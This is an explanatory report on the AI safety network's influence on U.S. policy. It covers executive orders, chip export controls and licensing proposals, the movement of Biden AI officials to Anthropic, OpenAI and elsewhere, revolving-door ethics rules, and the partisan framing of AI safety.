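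Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but on June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new order told national security and cybersecurity officials to develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and it invited companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before wider release. The Trump administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

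Some conservatives also supported a government testing body. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, said CAISI was still underfunded, as Fortune (2026) reported.

But Trump's system was weaker than Biden's in one important respect, because companies could decline to take part. His order also prohibits any licensing or preclearance requirement. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In May, Trump abruptly put off signing after lobbying by his former AI adviser David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2026).

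The Trump administration, which had little sympathy for effective altruism, therefore came to want early access to powerful models. Some government testing would probably have come without the network, once models became good enough at hacking to alarm security officials. The comparison is imperfect because Biden's order and the institute's agreements with the labs had already made testing familiar. The network probably helped the government start testing sooner and with compulsory reporting, a requirement Trump did not restore.

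### The chip export controls

People in the network were closer to the chip decision than to the AI order, because several were government officials at the time. Tarun Chhabra ran the NSC's technology directorate, and Ben Buchanan worked under him when the first controls came out in October 2022. Saif Khan, who had studied semiconductors at CSET, was on the same staff. The news site Semafor, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports.

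Matheny claimed in October 2023 that RAND had "informed new export controls", probably referring to the tightening that month. He didn't say which analyses he meant or what the government had done with them. At some point a Horizon fellow at BIS also researched how export controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Horizon's profile of the fellow, as the Washington Examiner described it, mentions research but not writing any rules.

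There is good evidence that people from CSET helped design the controls, but there are also several reasons to think the United States would have adopted something similar without them. The first Trump administration had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from many foreign-made chips in 2020, using the same legal power over goods made abroad with American technology. Biden also had a broader policy of competing with China, and former officials say his team wanted controls on chipmaking equipment as early as the transition.

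China hawks in both parties had their own reasons for wanting tough rules. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, later jointly raised concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China and its alleged use of gaps in the controls. Critics could attribute Banks's interest to the network because he had a Horizon fellow at the time, but that wouldn't explain Warren's interest.

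The technology industry also had a separate anti-China lobby. A group led by Jacob Helberg, which later got money from Peter Thiel's venture firm, helped draft and promote the law Biden signed to force the sale or ban of TikTok, according to the Daily Herald. The law's passage shows that China hawks could get a major technology law through Congress without help from AI safety groups, although this one didn't concern chips.

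Both camps wanted the controls because they worried about the Chinese military's use of AI, and many effective altruists also feared that Chinese developers would take too few precautions. The controls address both concerns, so they aren't evidence of which one mattered more to the officials who wrote them.

The network's influence is easier to see in the timing and target of the controls. BIS published the first ones about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about the chips used to train large AI models. Chhabra's staff included people who had studied those chips. Without these staff members, a tough China policy might have focused on particular companies or military suppliers, and only later on AI chips in general. This is an inference from their expertise and the dates, but it is more plausible than the claim that a few former think tank researchers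 persuaded a reluctant government to confront China.

The Examiner wrote that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports," which is too broad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, the worldwide framework from Biden's last days, but the older controls on China stayed in force. Trump later loosened those too. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than those Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. The next month, Commerce replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review.

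The older controls therefore stayed in place after the officials who designed them left, though in a weaker form. That suggests they had enough support elsewhere in Washington to last, but not enough to keep a president who wanted to sell more chips from weakening them.

### Alstott's licensing proposal

Alstott had been lobbying for stricter rules on AI for months before he testified. On April 19, 2023, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the plan was for Congress to pass licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

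He told the recipients that the document was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he wanted to keep the proposal private because it wasn't final. That is a normal reason not to publish a draft, but he had already sent it to dozens of staff members who might help write a law, and critics had no chance to respond. Some of the staff members may also have given it more weight because he worked at RAND.

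Open Philanthropy's first AI grant to RAND came the same month. RAND said the year's grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Alstott had probably worked on the proposal before the money arrived, and as a well-known effective altruist he already thought advanced AI was dangerous.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that would require companies to get a license to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the office's Horizon fellow, who had come from OpenAI, was helping with the licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry.

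The senators could easily have got the idea of licensing elsewhere. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the best-known AI company, had proposed it to their own subcommittee at a televised hearing in May. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security whose work had received an Open Philanthropy grant, also supported it. Given Altman's testimony, Alstott's private email probably wasn't decisive.

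Not everyone with ties to the network supported licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners." Anthropic had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than almost any other company, so his opposition counts against treating the donors, think tanks and labs as a single lobby.

After the September hearing, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." But the Blumenthal–Hawley framework never became law, Biden's order didn't include licensing, and Trump's later order ruled it out.

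A milder form of outside review may have better prospects. In 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require third-party audits of frontier developers, incident reports, and whistleblower protections, according to the accounting firm EY. The audits resemble the independent assessments Alstott recommended in 2023, though that alone doesn't show that the sponsors got the idea from him.

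### The GAIN AI Act

Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025, after Biden had left office, to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. Critics cite the GAIN AI Act as an example of what a fellow might do for a funder's cause, though it came too late to be evidence of influence on Biden's policy.

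Banks's office hasn't said whether its Horizon fellow worked on the bill, for example by drafting some of the text or explaining how companies buy chips. Banks was already pressing for a harder line on Nvidia and China, so he would probably have introduced a similar bill anyway.

Altman and others in the industry doubted that such measures were needed, arguing that a shortage of high-end chips wasn't holding American companies back. If they were right, giving those companies priority in buying chips would have helped them little, though it could still have reduced sales to China.

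The evidence is better for another fellow, who worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Horizon credited her in a profile with work "supporting export controls," and she received an offer to stay in government afterward. An outside group was therefore paying her while she worked on a policy that many effective altruists favored. But the committee oversees export controls and would have needed someone to do that work even without Horizon.

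## Where did Biden's AI officials go after January 2025?

Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, three of Biden's best-known AI officials, took roles at Anthropic within about six months of the administration's end. Most of their senior colleagues went to universities and think tanks. OpenAI has hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic has, if the count includes those who never worked on AI.

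### The moves to Anthropic

Kelly was the first to move. She left the AI Safety Institute on February 5, 2025, about two weeks into Trump's term, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and joined Anthropic in March as head of Beneficial Deployments. Her biography at Concordia, a nonprofit that runs policy conferences, describes the job only as making sure AI benefits all humanity. Her team helps nonprofits, schools and researchers use Claude, so it isn't a lobbying post. But while Kelly led the institute, it signed an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release.

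By about mid-2025, Chhabra had followed. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, an item from a gossip newsletter, called him a recent hire. As head of national security policy, he works on some of the subjects he handled at the NSC. He is also a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank that has long employed former Republican officials, according to a witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

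Buchanan became an adviser to Anthropic, but his main job is assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University. The Daily Beast gave no start date, hours or pay for the advisory role. An adviser might work an hour a month or several days a week.

Anthropic also hired less prominent people. Benjamin Merkel, a legislative analyst there, had been Biden's liaison to the Senate in the last year of the term, which was not an AI job. Joel Meyer had set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now runs its work with civilian federal agencies at Anthropic. Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee came from the National Security Council staff.

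The new administration noticed. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that the hires had aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI.

### Universities, nonprofits and other companies

The table covers eleven senior officials who led or advised on some part of Biden's AI policy. They are prominent people, not a random sample.

| Official | Post under Biden | Later work |
|---|---|---|
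| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of AISI | Anthropic |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC coordinator for technology | Anthropic; Hoover Institution |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | Johns Hopkins University; adviser to Anthropic |
| Saif Khan | AI adviser to the commerce secretary | Institute for Progress |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at AISI | Stayed in government; OpenAI Foundation board from September 2026 |
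| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer of AISI | Brookings Institution |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser at AISI | Stanford University |
| Bruce Reed | Chair of the White House AI Council | Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group |
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | Harvard University |
| Gina Raimondo | Commerce secretary | RAISE US, a nonprofit on AI and jobs |
| Lisa Monaco | Deputy attorney general | Microsoft |

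Several of these people returned to the kind of work they had done before. Reich was already a Stanford professor, and Khan had come from a think tank. Others were new to the field, such as Reed, a longtime Democratic policy aide who now runs AI work at an advocacy group.

Monaco has the most senior corporate job on the list. At the Justice Department, she started an AI initiative and told prosecutors to seek harsher sentences for crimes that AI made more dangerous. Microsoft made her its president of global affairs in 2025, and that September Trump publicly demanded that the company fire her. Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration also angered the new administration.

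Some of these jobs are hard to classify. Chhabra works for a lab and a think tank, and Buchanan works for a university and advises a lab. Raimondo co-leads a nonprofit, but OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in it, and the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) describes it as industry-backed. Anyone counting these people has to decide which job matters more, and because the group is small, a few such decisions could noticeably change the result.

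### Paul Christiano

Most of Biden's appointees left, but Christiano stayed at the institute after the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. On September 9, 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the whole organization. He also attends meetings of the company's own board as a nonvoting observer, according to the foundation.

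Press accounts differ on whether he has left the government. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. The foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI. The foundation is probably right, since it also had to explain what he would stop doing there. He will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

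Christiano's recusal bars him from taking part in testing any company's model, which was the core of his job at the institute. CAISI can still ask him about standards or ways to reduce risk, but it has lost one of its most experienced testers.

Financial News reported that he left Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when he joined the institute in 2024. Two years later he joined the board that controls Anthropic's main rival.

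In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 percent risk that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI over the next year, and a 15 percent risk over the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and that his decision was not an endorsement of the company's safety practices.

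A new board member's public statement is not neutral evidence of his motives, but this one would be strange to publish if he had mainly wanted to reassure regulators about OpenAI. It also matches what he had argued for years before entering government.

AISI's other leaders didn't move as a group either (see table). Conrad Stosz, who had led the institute's policy work, went to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models.

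### What the two counts measure

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, published the larger of two attempts to count where Biden's people went. On August 3, 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials at AI industry companies. A week later the Revolving Door Project had raised the total to more than 100. Its newsletter of August 12 gave figures for the leading employers:

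| Employer | Former senior Biden officials |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 |
| Anthropic | 14 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Palantir | 3 |

These four companies account for 48 people, so more than half of those on the list work somewhere else. The project defined the industry broadly to include chipmakers, defense contractors, lobbying groups, consulting firms with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups. A former official at an investment firm counts the same as one who writes policy for a frontier lab.

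The researchers started from AI companies and searched for employees and board members who had worked in the executive branch under Biden. This is a sensible way to find people who made the move, but it can't show how common the move was, because it leaves out everyone who went to a law school or a state government. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, and the tracker also includes some senior career officials, so a hundred people are a small fraction of those who left.

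The project also didn't require anyone to have worked on AI in government. Its newsletter names 13 people as hires of the four companies but describes AI work in government for only one, Meyer. Two others, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, came to OpenAI from the Commerce Department office that paid for new chip factories. Chhabra's portfolio included AI, and some of the others may have dealt with it too. But the three named at Meta had spent much of their time at the State Department, one of them as a senior official for European affairs.

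The project's total also doesn't measure departures in January 2025, because the project looked for people who had served under Biden and now work in the industry, regardless of when they left. The total could include someone who resigned in 2023.

The list still shows which companies recruited from the administration and what experience they wanted. OpenAI's named hires include Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official for special operations who now manages its national security partnerships with the government, and Sasha Baker, who had worked at the Pentagon and the NSC and went into national security policy at OpenAI. Their experience would help a company that wants defense contracts, whatever they think about the long-term risks of AI.

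Pirate Wires instead started with the officials, and found most of Biden's top AI staffers at universities and think tanks. It looked at 35 former staffers whose work had involved AI policy, and at 10 people from a Defense Department office whom it considered less partisan.

That is a better guide to Biden's AI staff, because the group includes people who never joined a company. Its weakness is how the group was selected. "Touched AI policy" could describe someone who spent four years on chip controls or someone who edited one section of an executive order, and the article focused on the people who seemed most likely to matter in future. A list of everyone who worked on AI under Biden might show a different split, particularly among junior staff.

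Both publishers had a political purpose. The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic president to keep people with senior AI industry jobs out of top posts, so it had a reason to find as many of them as it could. Pirate Wires belongs to Mike Solana, an executive at Peter Thiel's venture firm. Its article mocked the Biden team as too cautious, so it had little reason to play down the number of officials moving to Anthropic if it had found many.

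### Testing David Sacks's claim

On March 1, 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media group. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology two days before the post.

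Sacks was responding to a 2024 interview with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said Biden officials had told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" under government protection. Andreessen didn't name the officials, so nobody can check Sacks's claim if he meant only the people in those meetings. MRC wrote that Anthropic had since hired the officials behind that agenda, but didn't name any of them either.

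Most readers probably took Sacks to mean Biden's AI staff in general. That claim is wrong for every group for which there is evidence:

| Group | At Anthropic | Not at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven senior officials in the earlier table | 2 on staff, 1 adviser | 8 |
| Revolving Door Project's list of more than 100 officials in the industry | 14 | More than 85 |

The second row should have been the most favorable to Sacks, because its list excludes everyone who did not go into the industry. Even so, Anthropic employed only about one in seven of the people listed, and OpenAI employed 1.5 times as many as Anthropic.

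The Pirate Wires group is also evidence against his claim. If most of the top people are at universities and think tanks, no single company can have hired most of them. Even if all 14 people the Revolving Door Project found at Anthropic were among the 35 staffers in the Pirate Wires article, the other 21 would have gone elsewhere. The number of those 35 at Anthropic is almost certainly lower than 14, since the Revolving Door Project's count includes people from across the government.

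Sacks's claim would have been better supported if he had limited it to Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan. They arguably had more responsibility for policy on advanced AI than any other officials below the level of Sullivan and Raimondo, and all three had roles at Anthropic by the middle of 2025. The named hires at OpenAI came mostly from defense and chip manufacturing. Anthropic hired fewer former officials than OpenAI but recruited more of the people who had led AI policy.

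He was also roughly right about the timing for those three. Kelly's move took about a month, and Chhabra's took perhaps five, an ordinary interval for someone leaving a senior White House post.

Sacks could also have mentioned some older ties. Of the seven officials who had come into Biden's AI posts from labs, think tanks or the intelligence agencies' research arm, four have had a formal role at Anthropic. Chhabra is an employee, Buchanan is an adviser, and Christiano and Jason Matheny served on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. This suggests that Anthropic and the officials were part of the same small circle well before 2025. But only Chhabra and Buchanan took up their roles after the administration ended. Of the other three officials, Jeff Alstott went to RAND, Khan is at a think tank, and neither the Revolving Door Project nor The Daily Beast named Tantum Collins among Anthropic's hires.

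### The labs' Republican hires

On February 13, two weeks before Sacks wrote his post, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. The company was also using lobbying firms with ties to each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. One of them, Ballard Partners, has close links to Trump.

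Anthropic had started trying to hire Republicans before that. In June 2025, after months of searching, it was close to hiring one as its top government relations executive. The Information reported that the company called off the hire after further internal discussion and promoted Sarah Heck, an employee who had worked in the Obama administration. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said another person would join under Heck as the company's main contact in Washington, but wouldn't say which party that person belonged to.

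In August 2025 Anthropic named two former senators, Roy Blunt, a Republican from Missouri, and Jon Tester, a Democrat from Montana, to a new advisory council on national security and the public sector. A seat on the council is a much weaker tie than a board seat, since its members advise the company but don't vote on how to run it.

Both labs then began hiring from Trump's second administration. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Ball, who had helped shape Trump's early AI policy, would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. His job covers OpenAI's frontier AI policy and internal governance. Ball had often publicly criticized both the AI industry and the government.

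In September, Sihao Huang joined Anthropic as head of frontier compute strategy. He had led the AI team at OSTP, where he coordinated work on national security and semiconductors. Like some Biden officials, he went from chip policy to Anthropic. OpenAI soon confirmed that it had hired Thomas Lind, who had led AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. By October, Anthropic had hired at least two former Trump officials that year and OpenAI at least three, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press.

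Combined with the Revolving Door Project's figures, these counts show about seven Biden hires for every Trump hire at each lab: 14 to 2 at Anthropic and 22 to 3 at OpenAI. The two ratios are so close partly by chance, because the numbers come from different methods and the Trump figures are minimums for a single year. But they don't suggest that Anthropic favors Democrats more than OpenAI does. The imbalance at both companies also has an innocent explanation. Biden's whole administration was looking for work in January 2025, while most of Trump's current officials still have government jobs.

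Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Cailian Press that the labs wanted Trump's people because the administration can affect their business through federal purchasing, export controls and decisions about which suppliers are a security risk, and has been willing to use those powers. She said the companies had learned from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that good relations with the White House benefit them. She suggested that officials accept the jobs because the labs are preparing to sell shares to the public, and because some officials think they can shape AI governance more from inside a lab than from a government office.

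None of these reasons depends on party, and they would explain Chhabra's move about as well as Huang's. However, a former Biden official in 2025 could offer Anthropic expertise and agency contacts but little goodwill in Trump's White House. Some of the company's choices that spring are hard to explain if it cared only about access to the new administration.

### Rules for former officials

Neither federal law nor Biden's ethics rules prohibited any of these people from working for an AI company. The rules mainly limited their contact with the government on an employer's behalf.

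The main law restricting former officials is section 207 of the federal criminal code. It permanently bars them from trying to influence the government for someone else on a specific matter with named parties, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially while in office. The testing agreement between AISI and Anthropic looks like such a matter. If Kelly worked on it personally and substantially, she can never argue Anthropic's side of that agreement to the government.

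The chip export controls are a general regulation that applies to a whole industry, so the permanent ban wouldn't stop Chhabra from discussing them with officials, even though he helped create them. He would more likely have faced the one-year ban, which bars former senior officials from contacting their old agency on behalf of another party about any official business. For those who left with Biden, it ended in January 2026.

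The one-year ban covers only employees who count as senior under the law, which depends on a pay threshold that the U.S. Office of Government Ethics publishes each year. Two people who did similar work at different salaries can therefore face different rules. The law also lets former officials advise their new employers in private. On his first day at Anthropic, Chhabra could have explained how the NSC makes decisions, as long as he did not disclose confidential government information.

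Biden required his appointees to sign an ethics pledge, in which they agreed to observe the one-year ban for two years and to extend it to contacts with senior White House staff. They also agreed not to lobby senior executive branch officials until the end of his administration or for two years after leaving, whichever was later, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Biden Issues Ethics Executive Order for Appointees*. The lobbying promise did not cover Congress. For those who left on Biden's last day, the two years would run until January 2027.

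Trump revoked the order behind the pledge on January 20, 2025. It is unclear whether this released people who had already signed, since they had agreed that the pledge's commitments were binding and legally enforceable. Trump had also cancelled his own appointees' pledge at the end of his first term. If the revocation did release Biden's former appointees, they had to observe only the shorter limits in the criminal law, which made it easier for them to lobby the Trump administration.

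The pledge may not have covered some of the officials who matter most here. It applied to appointees, and Buchanan was on loan from Georgetown under the IPA, so he probably never had to sign unless he later received a political appointment. Christiano is still in government, so the rules for current officials apply to him. Those rules treat the financial interests of an organization as an official's own if the official sits on its board, so his recusal from OpenAI matters is legally required.

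Officials negotiating for a job while still in office must stay out of government matters that would affect the prospective employer's finances. Those who file public financial reports must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting such talks. If Kelly or Chhabra began job talks with Anthropic while still in office, their notices should give the dates, but agencies don't routinely publish these notices.

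## Do the ties make AI safety a Democratic project?

The evidence only partly supports calling AI safety a Democratic project. Many people in the network worked for a Democratic president, and its largest donors have given heavily to Democrats. But Republicans have backed versions of its main policies, including chip controls and government testing of AI models. Several of Trump's advisers and allies still treat AI safety as a cause of the left, and one researcher may have lost a government job in 2026 because of that view.

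### The partisan argument

Much of the argument starts with a story told by Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. In May 2024 the two went to Washington and met "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core," he told the New York Times in an interview quoted by Mind Matters. On Joe Rogan's podcast that November, he said the officials had warned them not to bother starting AI companies. "It's going to be two or three companies and we're just gonna control them," he recalled them saying. Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that. "You go endorse Donald Trump!" Andreessen answered, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

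David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, directed the complaint at Anthropic. On October 14, 2025, he wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Six days later he added a partisan charge in reply to Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor whose investment firm had put money into Anthropic and who had called it "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025). Sacks said the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states" (Newsio, 2025, *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks claims*). In March 2026 he endorsed Andreessen's story and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic.

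Sriram Krishnan worked on AI alongside Sacks in the White House and was previously a partner at Andreessen's firm, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). He has said that the AI safety lobby was allied with the left. Ted Cruz had already connected AI safety with online speech in a September 2024 letter to RAND's Jason Matheny, writing that the Biden administration saw AI regulation as "a new opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict speech" (Senate Commerce Committee).

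Put together, their statements make an argument with four premises:

1. In 2024 senior Biden officials planned to leave AI to two or three companies that the government would control.
2. The officials who made Biden's AI policy were Democrats, and they moved to Anthropic when he left office.
3. Their policies serve the left, because "safety" rules let the government decide what AI may say, and Democratic states can pass rules that Congress won't.
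4. The donors behind AI safety organizations support Democrats.

The conclusion is that AI safety is a Democratic project and that a Republican administration should be wary of its people and ideas. The four men spoke at different times and for different purposes, so any of them might reject a step in the argument.

Claims about people, policies and donors also need separate evidence, because a Democrat can design a policy that Republicans like and a Democratic donor can fund neutral research.

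| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The people are Democrats | Their party registrations, campaign jobs and political donations, compared with those of other technology specialists |
| Their policies are Democratic | Bills and votes that split by party, or Republicans abandoning the policies once in power |
| The funders favor Democrats | The donors' political gifts. To show that this affected their AI work, also signs that party influenced which projects or fellows they paid for |

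### What did Biden officials tell Andreessen?

Andreessen and Horowitz almost certainly met White House officials, but it is much less certain what the officials said about AI. The two men described meeting officials on their own podcast in July 2024, months before the Rogan interview, and named Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the passage.

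Andreessen's descriptions of the officials vary. He told the Times that they were very senior. But in a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he described young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood," according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He may well have met both kinds of people. The difference matters for Sacks's post because Sacks implied that the officials in the story had gone to Anthropic. That is wrong if Andreessen meant Sullivan, who went to Harvard. If he meant junior aides, nobody can check where they went without their names.

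AI was also only one of Andreessen's reasons for backing Trump. On the July podcast, he and Horowitz gave three main arguments, about taxes, AI and cryptocurrency (Fortune (2024)). Techdirt, which is hostile to both men, argued that their real grievance was that Biden and some agency heads had refused to meet with them.

Andreessen's political history makes him somewhat more believable. He had supported five Democratic presidential candidates between 1996 and 2016, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. But as a startup investor, he would lose money if the government protected a few large companies, so he had good reason to be alarmed and also a reason to make the story sound as alarming as possible. By December 2024 he had donated at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups and said he was spending half his time at Trump's Florida home,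 where he advised on hiring and policy, according to the Revolving Door Project.

Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's account, saying he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard officials describe a plan to let only a few companies build AI (TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*). As head of OpenAI, Altman would have benefited from such a plan, so he had a reason to deny it. But he and other technology executives were by then giving money to Trump's inaugural fund, and he had little to gain from protecting Biden. He also may not have attended the meeting Andreessen described.

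The public record mostly contradicts the idea of a plan. In January 2024, four months before Andreessen's trip, officials from five White House offices, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department met to discuss competition in AI. They heard from outside groups, including the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. In its *Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the White House promised to use competition policy and antitrust law as new industries developed. Biden's AI order didn't require a license, and its main reporting rule applied only above a level of computing that few startups could afford.

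Some evidence helps explain Andreessen's impression. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris invited the chief executives of just four companies to discuss AI's risks, and Biden dropped by, according to the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An investor in small companies could reasonably have concluded that the White House saw the industry as a handful of firms.

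An official might also have predicted that only two or three companies could pay for the largest models, and Andreessen might have taken this as a threat. That wouldn't explain the words about control, which he has repeated in several interviews. If an official did say them, they were an alarming statement of intent. But Biden didn't carry out any such plan in his remaining eight months in office.

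Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser for AI, answered the broader charge in March 2025, when the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein put Andreessen's criticism to him in the interview *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. As Klein summarized Buchanan's position, the administration had done little to hold AI back, since everything was voluntary and it had asked only for safety data. Buchanan replied that policymakers needed to understand a technology before acting on it. He said the administration had tried to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, that would help the next team "whether it was us or someone else." His answer dealt with policy and did not address what anyone had told Andreessen. Calling everything voluntary was also a little too generous, since the order had a reporting requirement.

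### Are the people Democrats?

The party affiliations of Biden's staff can't show which party the wider AI safety movement belongs to, because anyone who looks for AI safety supporters in a Democratic administration will mostly find Democrats. Most of Biden's political appointees are probably Democrats, just as most of Trump's are probably Republicans. Elizabeth Kelly, for example, had worked on Biden's transition team.

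Some of the network's best-known people have also worked with Republicans. Matheny served on a White House AI committee under Trump, and Saif Khan has advised a House committee with a Republican chairman. These roles show that Republicans were willing to use their expertise, though not how either man votes.

A better test would compare political donations from staff at Horizon and CSET with those from staff at other Washington think tanks. A researcher could use Federal Election Commission records, which list the names and employers of people who give a candidate more than $200 in an election cycle. If 90 percent of the money from both groups went to Democrats, the preference for Democrats would not be specific to AI safety organizations.

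Sacks's claim that Biden's AI staff went to Anthropic is wrong for most of them, although it is right for three of the most important. Even if it were true of all of them, it wouldn't make Anthropic a Democratic company. Anne Neuberger, a top cybersecurity official in Biden's White House, joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2025, according to Axios' *Former top Biden cyber official joins VC firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2025), and that didn't make the firm a Democratic project.

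Trump's allies object to effective altruism (EA) as well as to Democratic ties. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a memo against EA circulated in the White House in September 2026. In it, a Trump political adviser who didn't work at the White House named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who "built the [EA] network" and wrote that the movement valued "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families." Amodei says he isn't a member.

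The White House and its allies think Anthropic employs too many "Biden-era liberals" and Democrats, according to Curi and Caputo. But the memo's main complaint is that effective altruists hold strange values, and these values, such as concern for shrimp, are no more Democratic than Republican. Some Democrats agree with the complaint. A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told the two reporters that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

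### Are the policies Democratic?

In his letter to RAND, Cruz made the most detailed case that the ties make AI safety a Democratic project. He wrote that Biden's order would measure AI companies against "woke AI 'safety' standards" from NIST. He also cited Harris, who had called disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy. His opening phrase about a "widespread censorship campaign" came from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about officials' contacts with social media companies. The majority ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

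Cruz's best evidence came from RAND's publications. A 2023 report from its homeland security division discussed tracking false information in the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds. In an April 2024 paper on AI and misinformation, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra suggested that the government consider "requirements for basic content moderation regimes" or make developers liable for content. Conservatives had reason to worry about both ideas, and Cruz was right that RAND had worked on AI safety and misinformation.

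But RAND published the 2024 paper about six months after Biden signed the order, so the paper can't have been one of its sources. The paper also dealt with different dangers from Jeff Alstott's recommendations to the Senate, which included checks on buyers of synthetic DNA. Those checks could stop a company from selling smallpox DNA to an unknown customer, but they wouldn't give the government any control over what people say online.

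Cruz also treated the civil rights advocates and the national security staff in Biden's Washington as one group, though some of the advocates disliked the AI safety network at least as much as he did. The advocates' causes were closer to the Democratic Party's usual program, so it is easier to call AI safety Democratic if one counts them as part of it.

Cruz's language influenced Republican officials, or at least they shared it. When Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he said "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security." But he kept the institute's tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which he could have ended if he had thought they were censorship.

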